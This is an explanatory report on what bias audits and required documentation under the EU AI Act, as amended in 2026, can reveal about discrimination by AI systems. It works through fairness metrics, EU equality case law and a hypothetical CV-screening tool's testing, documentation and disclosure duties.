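# What bias audits and required documentation can and cannot reveal about discrimination by AI systems under EU-style regulation

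## What counts as discrimination and how a bias audit measures it

A bias audit measures whether a system's outputs or errors differ between groups of people, such as women and men. Several laws now require such audits, or written documentation, from organisations that build or use software to rank job applicants, score borrowers, admit students or choose which welfare payments to investigate. The main European example is the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and classes these uses as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system (the organisation that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name) must test it and keep a file on its design, data and performance. The deployer (the organisation that uses it) has fewer duties. The main duties for these uses apply only from 2 December 2027, so the evidence on what such tests and files reveal comes mostly from older audit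 laws and from individual systems that were tested, documented and later re-examined.

The AI Act does not define discrimination. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a guide for national equality bodies, points out that providers must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, but have no guidance on how to recognise it. The legal meaning of discrimination comes from older equality directives and the judgments of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court.

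### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU equality law protects people against unequal treatment on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, which are known as protected characteristics. *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when one person is treated less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice puts people of one origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means of achieving that aim are appropriate and necessary.

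Direct and indirect discrimination differ most in the defences they allow. Indirect discrimination can be justified, while direct discrimination is allowed only in a few narrow exceptions, such as when a women's clothing brand hires only women to model its clothes (*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, 2025). Neither form requires intent, as Meding (2025) notes in *It's complicated*.

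In *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015), the Court of Justice applied both definitions to one set of facts. CHEZ, an electricity company, had placed its meters on pylons at a height of six to seven metres in districts where most residents were Roma, and at about 1.7 metres elsewhere. A shopkeeper in one of these districts, who was not Roma, complained that she could not read her meter. The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most residents. If the company had other reasons, the practice was still indirect discrimination unless the company could justify it, because it affected Roma in considerably greater proportions than other people.

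The justification test has several steps. The Court accepted that preventing fraud and protecting the network were legitimate aims. CHEZ then had to prove that tampering had really occurred, on what scale, and why a major risk remained some 25 years later; it could not simply call this "common knowledge". High meters were probably an appropriate means, meaning that they would achieve those aims. They were necessary only if no less restrictive measure would do so, and the Bulgarian equality commission had submitted that other distributors had moved their meters back down. Even if there was no alternative, the harm had to be proportionate to the aim, and the Court counted as harm the stigma for a whole district in which most people had done nothing wrong. It thought the practice looked disproportionate but left the final decision to the Bulgarian court.

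The line between direct and indirect discrimination is still being litigated. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-417/23* (2025) concerned a Danish law under which public housing areas face lease terminations partly because more than half their residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". The Court said that country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnic group, but that a criterion covering many ethnic origins can still be inseparably linked to ethnic origin, and that a law's preparatory documents may help to show this. For software, the equivalent evidence would be in design files and correspondence, not in a table of outputs.

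Under the directive, a claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and a statistical gap between groups can supply those facts. The respondent must then prove that there was no breach. In the Seymour-Smith case, the Court of Justice (1999) considered a British rule that protected employees from unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. It recommended comparing the proportions of men and women who met the condition, and told the national court to weigh the validity of the figures, the size of the gap and how long it had lasted. LawEuro's *Role of statistics and other data*, a reprint from the European handbook on non-discrimination law, reports that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified, which the Court did not regard as proof that a considerably smaller share of women met the condition. The ratio of the two rates is 0.89, which would also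 pass the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact.

EU law has no such fixed line. In CHEZ the Court said that a "particular disadvantage" need not be serious or obvious. Under a ruling summarised by Lexploria, a legal research service, statistics count only if they cover enough people and do not reflect chance or a short-term effect. A gap is therefore evidence of discrimination that a respondent may answer by challenging the figures or justifying the practice. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring software, stresses that a court may also find discrimination in a system that looks fair on a chosen metric.

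### Proxies

Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data, a common first response to the law, seldom works because other variables, called proxies, carry the same information. Postcode can stand in for ethnic origin, as the district did in Bulgaria, and Mittelstadt gives home ownership and taste in music as proxies for age. He also describes a CV-screening program that has learned to associate career breaks with poor performance. It can mark down people who took parental leave even if the data doesn't include their sex.

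*Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) proves that even weak proxies for group membership can allow a breach of the four-fifths rule. Suppose someone guesses each person's group from the remaining columns, and take the average of the error rates in the two groups. Random guessing gives 1/2. Let β be the share of the disadvantaged group that a system selects. The data then allow a breach if and only if some method of guessing has an average error of 1/2 − β/8 or lower. With β at 0.4, that threshold is 45%, only slightly better than random guessing. Removing the one or two most obvious proxies may leave many weaker ones that together still allow a breach. The theorem concerns what the data make possible, and a particular model may or may not breach the rule.

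A proxy can lead to direct or indirect discrimination. An employer who uses postcodes to avoid hiring from an ethnic group discriminates directly. The test for direct discrimination depends on the reasons for a decision, and it is less clear how a court would apply it to a postcode that a training algorithm selected without being programmed to. Deleting records of sex or ethnicity also makes it hard for an auditor to count results by group.

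### The confusion matrix

To count results by group, auditors usually start with a confusion matrix, a table comparing a system's predictions with what was true. For example, a hypothetical welfare office uses a system to flag payments for investigation. Groups A and B each have 1,000 recipients. Payment errors affect 500 people in group A and 200 in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
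| Error, flagged (true positives) | 400 | 160 |
| Error, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 40 |
| No error, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 40 |
| No error, not flagged (true negatives) | 400 | 760 |

Each of the usual measures divides some of these counts by a different total.

| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 50% | 20% |
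| True positive rate | rightly flagged ÷ all with an error | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all without an error | 20% | 5% |
| False discovery rate | wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 20% | 20% |
| False positive share | wrongly flagged ÷ everyone in the group | 10% | 4% |

The office could truthfully report that the system catches errors equally well in both groups and that a flag is equally reliable in both. But a recipient in group A whose payments are correct is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B. New York City's hiring audit law uses the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here the ratio is 0.4.

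The measures also require different data. An auditor can compute selection rates from the system's outputs alone. The false discovery rate requires the results of the investigations, and the false positive share requires those results and the size of each group. The false positive rate and the true positive rate also require the true status of people who were not investigated, which a real office rarely has. Mittelstadt makes the same point about lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

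Selection rates are also less reliable for small groups, because in a group of 20, one person moves the rate by five percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that comparing single figures with a fixed threshold often raises false alarms for small combined groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, and misses real disparities in large ones. Audits still need to include combined groups because, as Mittelstadt warns, discrimination against Black women can vanish from figures that cover only women or only Black applicants.

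### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The gap in false positive rates in the example follows from arithmetic. Write p for the true rate in a group, the share of people who really have an error; TPR for the true positive rate; FPR for the false positive rate; and PPV, the positive predictive value, for one minus the false discovery rate. In a group of N people the system rightly flags p × N × TPR. For every person it rightly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number of wrongly flagged people by the (1 − p) × N who have no error gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, made well known:

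FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

When TPR and PPV are both 0.8, the false positive rate is 20% (1 × 0.25 × 0.8) at a true rate of 0.5 and 5% (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8) at a true rate of 0.2.

Chouldechova showed that when true rates differ between groups, an imperfect system cannot have equal PPV, equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two usual exceptions, equal true rates and a perfect classifier. The formula also allows a third, a system that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups even if it misses some cases it should flag. Selection rates equal p × TPR/PPV, where p is a group's true rate, so when true rates differ, selection rates differ even if every prediction is correct.

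Improving one measure does not necessarily worsen another. Suppose an earlier version of the welfare system had wrongly flagged 160 people in group A instead of 100, with every other error unchanged. Its false positive rate for that group would have been 32% and its false discovery rate about 29%. Correcting those 60 extra errors would narrow the gap with group B on both measures, as well as on the selection rate and the false positive share. The theorem rules out perfect equality on every measure, but it does not justify leaving avoidable errors in place.

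A provider can also choose which measures to equalise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* simulates 20,000 people in two groups with true rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the threshold for the second group raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's, and brings its false negative rate to 26.6%. This wrongly flags more people in the second group and no fewer in the first. By the identity, roughly 73% of flags in the first group are then correct, against 54% in the second. If the groups are ethnic groups, using a separate threshold for each also treats people differently on the ground of ethnicity, and would need an exception such as the one for positive action.

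The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a US program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to receive a high-risk score as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, answered that a high-risk score was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County and confirmed both findings. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If the score has the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, that difference alone makes the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. This calculation takes the recorded reoffending rates as given, but they are biased if police are more likely to catch one group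 reoffending.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) shows that a false positive rate can fall without any change in the number of people wrongly detained, if more people who will not reoffend are added to the group being assessed. In the welfare example, adding 500 error-free recipients whom the system never flags would halve group A's rate to 10%, but the same 100 people would still face a needless investigation.

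The right measure depends on the harm. False positives matter most when a flag leads to detention, and false negatives when it leads to further medical examination. For hiring and lending, where past records may reflect prejudice and there is no agreed correct outcome, Mittelstadt's guide recommends comparing selection rates. Because providers can choose the metric, they can compute several and publish only the one that makes their system look fairest, which Meding describes as "fairness hacking".

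### Data, outputs and outcomes

People use the word "bias" for problems in data, outputs and outcomes. Bias in data includes groups with too few records, files that are more often incomplete for some people, and labels that repeat past prejudice. The confusion matrix measures bias in outputs. Bias in outcomes concerns what finally happens to people, such as who gets the job and whose benefit stops.

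A finding at one point does not necessarily hold at the next. A balanced data set can still produce skewed outputs through proxies. Ferrara observes that equal outputs can also hide unequal treatment, when a model favours a group on one variable and penalises it on another so that the effects cancel. Outcomes depend on what staff do with a score. Chouldechova models a simple policy in which a high-risk score brings a longer penalty. The average difference in penalty between groups is the gap in their flagging rates multiplied by the extra penalty a flag brings. If a flag suspends a benefit for four weeks, blameless people in group A lose 0.8 weeks on average and those in group B lose 0.2. If a flag brings extra help, the same gap benefits group A. The matrix will not show whether caseworkers disregard flags for one group only.

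### Who carries out the audit

Four different exercises are called audits. The first is a test that developers run on their own system. Their staff can see the training data, the model and the error rates, but they also choose the groups, the metrics and what to record. This is the main form of checking under the AI Act, and Mittelstadt considers it weaker than outside assessment. He imagines a skin cancer program that works badly on darker skin. Its maker could declare a low expected accuracy for those patients, and the program would then perform as documented.

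An auditor hired by the provider or deployer gives the system a second review, but the client usually supplies the data and sets the scope. A regulator has legal powers to demand documents or order tests, so the organisation under inspection cannot simply refuse. Outside investigators, such as journalists, academics or campaigners, have no such powers and often have to work from public records or the system's visible behaviour. ProPublica could not see inside COMPAS, but it chose its own measure and published a gap in error rates that the developer's preferred test would not have shown.

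## The EU AI Act: what must be tested, written down and shown to authorities

A hypothetical software company in Ghent, with 60 employees, sells a tool for screening CVs. The tool gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100 and proposes the highest scorers for interview. The company trained it on five years of decisions by recruiters at earlier clients. The company's newest customer is a private logistics firm. Under the AI Act, the software company is the provider and the logistics firm is the deployer.

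The rules that apply to them changed in July 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the whole Act with the changes marked.

### Classification and the exemption

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, among them software that analyses and filters job applications. A provider can claim an exemption under Article 6(3) if its system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also do one of four limited things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions, or prepare for an assessment. A program that only converts CVs into a common layout might qualify. The Ghent tool can't, because the exemption never covers a system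 that profiles people. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects such as performance at work, which includes scoring applicants.

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasoning before the sale, register the system and show the reasoning to national authorities on request. It does not have to test the system for bias or prepare technical documentation. The European Commission proposed ending registration for exempted systems, but the law firm Lewis Silkin reports that the proposal failed. The European Union's amending regulation did shorten the registration entry by deleting two items from Annex VIII, including a short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. The public will see which of the four conditions for exemption a provider relies on, but not its reasoning.

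An employer can also become a provider. If the logistics firm cancelled its contract and used a general-purpose chatbot to rank CVs instead, it would be changing the chatbot's intended purpose, and Article 25 would place the provider's duties on the firm. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the firm documentation, information on known failures and technical access for testing. The developer would not have to do so if it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and the firm would then have to document a model it might know very little about.

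### Risks, metrics and thresholds

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the tool's life. The company must identify and reduce known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. An obvious risk here is that the tool has learned to prefer men for warehouse jobs because earlier recruiters did. The file would show whether the company considered this risk, what it did about it and how much of the risk remains.

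The article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving information to customers. For example, the provider need not address the risk that a customer's managers will ignore high scores for older applicants, except by designing the system for human oversight and warning about misuse. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the provider makes that judgement and the Act doesn't define an acceptable level.

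The company must test the tool before selling it, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it chooses itself and defines in advance. It could require an impact ratio of at least 0.8, cap the difference in error rates between women and men, or set a target for accuracy alone. If the records are dated, an authority can check whether the company chose its metric before or after seeing the results, and so detect some of the "fairness hacking" that Meding describes. But a company may still choose a metric in advance because it expects the tool to pass.

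### Examining the data for bias

The European Commission's *Article 10* contains the Act's most direct duty to look for discrimination. Providers must examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom customers will use the system, and must take account of the setting in which it will be used. The file for a recruitment system might therefore show that women wrote only 12% of the CVs for warehouse jobs, or that every CV came from Flanders although the customer also recruits in Portugal.

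The company must also formulate its assumptions about what the data measure. Its main assumption is that applicants whom recruiters invited to interview were more suitable than those they rejected. If the company states this openly in the file, readers can see that the tool learned from the recruiters' preferences, which might be more informative than a table of group sizes.

Article 10 doesn't list which groups to compare, require providers to examine combined groups, or set a threshold at which a difference becomes a problem. Because it governs data sets and not scores, a reader who wants to know how the tool treats people has to look at the test results.

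### Using sensitive data to detect bias

To compare groups, the company has to know who belongs to them, and CVs seldom state ethnic origin or sexual orientation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the company can compare women with men, or older with younger applicants, under the GDPR's ordinary rules.

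The 2024 Act already contained an exception for detecting and correcting bias, but only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the European Union's amending regulation moved it to a new Article 4a and widened it. The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and the company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
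- The company limits re-use of the data technically and protects them with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the company documents that access.
- The company doesn't transmit the data to other parties or let them see the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
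- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

Suppose the company suspects that the tool marks down applicants of Moroccan origin. It could first test the tool on pairs of artificial CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores differ, the company has found a bias without using data on anyone's ethnic origin, so using such data to detect that bias would probably not be strictly necessary. If the scores are equal, the tool might still penalise a combination of postcode, school and work history that is common among applicants of Moroccan origin. The company would then have a better case for using real applicants' ethnic data, though Article 4a does not oblige any applicant to supply it.

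Some of the safeguards also make outside checking harder. On a strict reading, the ban on transmission prevents the logistics firm from giving its applicants' ethnic data to the company that can test the model. It may also prevent sharing the data with an independent auditor, although an auditor working on the company's instructions might not count as another party. Because the company must delete the data, an authority that later doubts the result may be unable to repeat the test on the same people.

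The law firm Lewis Silkin says the amendment covers providers of high-risk systems and both providers and deployers of other AI systems. The Official Journal text also includes deployers of high-risk systems, so the logistics firm may use Article 4a too. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) states that the amendment creates no obligation to detect bias. This is correct for Article 4a(2), which gives permission to deployers of any AI system and providers of systems that are not high-risk, and expressly creates no such duty. The Ghent company's duty comes from Article 10, and the amendment left that duty in place.

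The provider must therefore look for bias, which the employer is allowed but not required to do. The provider tests on data from earlier clients, and the logistics firm may attract very different applicants, so these tests may miss bias that affects them. To the extent that the firm controls the input data, it must make sure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative, but the Act does not require it to compare the tool's scores between groups.

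### The technical documentation

The company must complete its technical documentation before the first sale, keep it up to date and hold it at the authorities' disposal for ten years. The minimum contents are in the European Commission's *Annex IV*. Several items bear on unequal treatment. The file has to contain:

- the design choices, with the assumptions made about groups of people, what the system optimises for and any trade-offs;
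- where the training data came from, and how the company selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", with test logs and all test reports, dated and signed;
- the degree of accuracy for the specific groups on which customers will use the system;
- the foreseeable sources of discrimination, and an account of why the performance metrics are appropriate.

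These documents reveal more than an outsider normally sees. The signed reports could show that an early version failed a test and what the company changed before the next one. The description of what the system optimises for would show that the tool imitates recruiters' choices and was never trained on how well people later did the job. A court could use these documents as evidence, as the Danish housing ruling suggests.

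The numbers may reveal less. Suppose the company tests the tool on 1,000 past applications from men and 1,000 from women, and defines accuracy as agreement with the recruiters' decisions.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters invited, tool proposes | 225 | 125 |
| Recruiters invited, tool rejects | 75 | 75 |
| Recruiters rejected, tool proposes | 75 | 75 |
| Recruiters rejected, tool rejects | 625 | 725 |
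| Accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |

The company can truthfully report equal accuracy for both sexes, but the tool proposes women at two-thirds the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.67. Among the applicants whom recruiters had invited, it proposes 75% of the men and 62.5% of the women. The annex requires accuracy by group but does not mention selection rates. An authority could object that accuracy is a poor measure of discriminatory impact, and the company would have to defend its choice, but the Act does not list acceptable measures. A harmonised standard could supply a method, but the European standards bodies were still behind schedule when the amendment passed.

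Article 15 doesn't fill this gap, because it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a figure and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. It does address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after sale. If the Ghent tool retrained itself on interviews it had influenced, the company would have to reduce the risk that biased scores shape later ones.

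The 2024 Act already let small and medium-sized enterprises supply the Annex IV elements in simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger companies, called "small mid-caps". According to Orrick, a small mid-cap has fewer than 750 employees and turnover or assets below a set limit. The Ghent company easily qualifies, as would many other makers of recruitment software. How much their files reveal about bias will depend on the form the Commission draws up.

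### What the employer receives

The logistics firm has no right under the Act to see the technical documentation. It receives the instructions for use, which must state the tool's purpose, its expected accuracy and the metrics used, and any known circumstances that may endanger fundamental rights. The instructions must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", according to Osborne Clarke's copy of Article 13. The tool's provider could therefore keep accuracy figures by age group in its technical documentation and argue that the logistics firm did not need them.

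The tool must also be able to record events automatically. For certain biometric identification systems, the Act lists the minimum these logs must contain, including the time of each use and the data that led to a match. It has no such list for recruitment tools, so their logs need not record an applicant's sex or whether the recruiter followed the score. Both companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If an applicant complains in the eighth month, the record of their score may already have been deleted, even if the design file still exists.

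The firm must assign trained staff to oversee the tool, and the company must design it so that those staff can disregard or reverse a score. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. The file would describe the override button but not how often recruiters use it or for which applicants.

### Self-assessment and registration

Before selling the tool, the company must carry out a conformity assessment. Article 43 prescribes internal control for recruitment software, so no outside body takes part. The company checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, according to the EU's amending regulation.

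A guide by the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a think tank, sets out the assessment as a series of questions, including whether a risk management system is in place, whether the provider used high-quality data sets and whether it has drawn up the technical documentation. A company can answer yes to all three and still have a tool that favours men. The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, which for this tool means that the company has judged itself compliant.

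The company must also register the tool in an EU database. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the database is open to the public except for entries on some security-related systems, and only public bodies have to register their use of a system. A job applicant could look up the Ghent tool in the database but would not learn from it that the logistics firm uses the tool.

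Annex VIII requires a database entry to describe the tool's purpose, inputs and operating logic, and to include the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. It doesn't require test results. But because the instructions are in the database, any figures by group that the company considered "appropriate" for customers will also be public. A company that prefers not to publish such figures therefore has a reason to leave them out of its instructions.

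### Monitoring after sale and incident reports

Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs throughout its life, following a plan that is part of the technical documentation. The 2024 text required the Commission to set a binding template for this plan. The amendment replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The article does not require the company to count interviews or hires by group, and the company depends on its customers for much of that information.

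The instructions for use could make up for this. The logistics firm must follow them and base its monitoring of the tool on them. If they required customers to compare selection rates for women and men every quarter, the firm would have to do so. The Act lets the provider decide whether to include such an instruction.

Discrimination can also count as a "serious incident". The definition in Article 3 covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death, damage to infrastructure or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The provider must normally report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The authority must pass reports about fundamental rights to organisations such as the national equality body. An employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider and the authority.

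This duty is hard to apply to a statistical gap. A death is easy to recognise, but an impact ratio of 0.67 may be lawful if the employer can justify it. Before reporting, the company would have to conclude that its own product had led its customer to discriminate unlawfully. Incident reports are therefore more likely to follow a court ruling or a newspaper investigation than to reveal a pattern nobody had noticed. Article 20 sets a lower threshold for corrective action, since a provider needs only reason to consider that its system breaches the Act before it must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

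### Who may see the file

Each EU country designates market surveillance authorities to enforce the Act. They can demand the technical documentation, the logs the provider controls and, under Article 74, the training and testing data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. If an AI developer sells a recruitment tool built on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office supervises that developer instead. National authorities still supervise employers that merely buy the tool.

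Equality bodies are public institutions that promote equal treatment and help people who suffer discrimination. The 2024 text let them request documentation directly from companies. Under the amended Article 77, they ask the market surveillance authority instead, and they must still show that they need the material for their mandate. The authority must provide it without undue delay, requesting it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The amendment also requires the authorities to cooperate. Equality bodies keep any power they have under other laws to approach companies directly.

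Where the documents are not enough to establish whether a breach occurred, the European Commission's *Article 77* lets equality bodies send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to organise technical testing of the system. The authority must do so within a reasonable time and involve the equality body closely. For the Ghent tool, an equality body could ask for selection rates by ethnic origin even if the company had measured only accuracy. This is the only point in the process where someone other than the provider can choose the measure. The equality body must first know that the tool exists and have grounds for concern, and the testers will need suitable data.

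| Record | Authority | Equality body | Employer | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and test reports | On reasoned request | Through the authority, if needed for its mandate | No right under the Act | No |
| Instructions for use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the public database |
| Logs | Those the companies control | Through the authority | Those it controls | No right under the Act |
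| Explanation of one decision | Can investigate a complaint | Can support the applicant | Must provide it | Yes, on request |

A rejected applicant can ask the firm for an explanation under *Article 86* of the AI Act (European Commission). The right applies if the firm based its decision on the tool's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the applicant considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. If another EU law already grants the same right, that law applies instead. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

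A woman might learn that she scored 41, that the firm interviewed nobody below 60, and that a two-year gap in her employment lowered her score. If she spent those years on parental leave, the explanation would be a useful clue to indirect discrimination. But a claim usually needs evidence about women as a group, and Article 86 doesn't entitle her to figures for other applicants. She can go to an equality body or complain to the market surveillance authority. Either body could obtain the test reports, but confidentiality rules limit what it may pass on to her.

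### The new dates and older systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can lawfully test for bias while they prepare.

The Act's high-risk rules will cover a system that is on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. Orrick writes "substantially modified" instead, and a recital (one of the numbered explanations before a law's articles) in the 2024 Act treats a significant design change and a substantial modification as equivalent in substance. The Act defines a substantial modification partly as a change that the provider did not plan in its initial conformity assessment. An older system never had such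 an assessment, so it is unclear whether, for example, retraining the Ghent tool on new CVs would count.

The date of the first sale matters more than the date a particular employer buys the tool. According to a recital in the amending regulation, a provider that has lawfully placed one unit on the market may keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. If the Ghent company makes its first sale in November 2027, it can supply that version to new employers in 2029 without compiling the file. The exemption also covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so those employers would apparently not owe applicants an Article 86 explanation either. The GDPR and equality law would still apply.

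Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design never changes. Orrick describes this deadline as covering "any type of AI system", but the Official Journal text limits it to high-risk ones. A welfare office's older high-risk system will therefore need documentation by that date, while a system for private employers may never need it if its design stays the same.

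### The case for and against the delay

According to the amending regulation's recitals, the delay was needed because standards, national authorities and assessment frameworks were late, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. The lack of standards matters particularly for bias because, without an agreed method, the Ghent company and its competitors would each have invented their own test. Nobody could have compared their results, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities that were supposed to receive them.

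However, the Act never made compliance depend on standards. Annex IV requires a provider that has applied no standards to describe its own solutions in detail. A company doesn't need a standard to record where its training data came from, or to report accuracy separately for women and men. For sixteen more months, providers of these systems have no duty under the Act to examine their data for bias or to give authorities a file, although according to the recitals the changes do not reduce protection. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

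The delay also exempts more systems. The 2024 text already exempted those launched before August 2026, and the new date adds every tool launched in the following sixteen months. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged, even when a redesign would make the tool fairer. The shortage of standards and authorities is a good reason to postpone the duties, but not to keep tools launched during the postponement exempt after it ends.

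### Similar laws elsewhere

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, follows a similar pattern. For "high-impact" systems, including those for hiring and loan decisions, it requires risk management, human oversight and records of the measures taken. Operators need only make an effort to assess effects on fundamental rights, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Colorado adopted a law in 2024 that would have required developers to document high-risk systems and deployers to assess their impact every year, with an explicit duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The state postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the impact assessments and concentrates on notices and explanations for the people affected.

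## The draft European standard for managing bias

The AI Act requires the Ghent company to look for bias but doesn't specify how to measure it or how much is allowed. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard to fill that gap. The draft, prEN 18283, covers how a provider should choose a measure of bias, test its system and record the results. It opened for public comment in October 2026.

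### From a legal duty to a checklist

Standards are technical documents that companies follow voluntarily. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects to support the AI Act, including risk management, accuracy and the quality of data sets. For data sets, it asked for "procedures for detecting and addressing biases and potential for proxy discrimination" (Davis and Schmidt, 2025, *Standardised bias?*).

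Once the two bodies finish a standard, the Commission checks it against the request and, if it is adequate, cites it in the Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements.

For example, Article 10 obliges the Ghent company to take "appropriate measures" to detect bias, and two competent engineers could disagree about what those are. A standard can replace the phrase with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company has listed the groups at risk and whether it wrote down its limit before it ran the test.

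### What the presumption means for a regulator

A provider that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, so authorities must assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider may use another method, but must then show that the method satisfies the Act. Mittelstadt therefore expects most providers to find the standard the easiest way to comply.

Suppose a Belgian authority receives a complaint that the Ghent tool favours men, and the company replies that it followed a cited bias standard. To object, the authority has to show that the company didn't follow the standard, that the problem lies outside what the standard covers, or that the standard itself is deficient. It can no longer object just because it would have preferred another test.

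The presumption applies only to the AI Act's requirements, so it does not bind a court hearing a claim under the equality directives. Article 82 of the Act requires authorities to act against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights. A regulator who suspects discrimination can therefore intervene even if the system complies, but a complete file makes it harder to prove a breach of the Act.

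### Groups, metrics and the bias profile

Under the draft, a provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (Napolitano, 2026, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means*). Article 21 prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" those it lists. Its list is longer than the equality directives' list and includes language, social origin and property. The Ghent company, for instance, would have to consider applicants who write poor Dutch, as well as women and older people.

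The provider then chooses a metric for each risk and justifies the choice. According to the draft, a system cannot do best on every metric at once.

An authority can test a written justification. If the Ghent company chose to equalise true positive rates, for example, it would have to explain how it knows which applicants were qualified. Its only evidence is whom earlier recruiters invited, so an authority could cite Mittelstadt's advice to compare selection rates instead.

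Next, the provider sets its error tolerances, meaning how large a difference it will accept, before it runs the tests. All of this goes into a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation.

The draft's official scope is worded less demandingly. It includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", according to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project. Article 10, however, concerns discrimination that EU law prohibits, whether or not a company considers it unwanted. Starting from the Charter reduces the risk that a provider will leave an inconvenient group out of its specification, but the provider still decides which of the listed groups are at risk from its tool.

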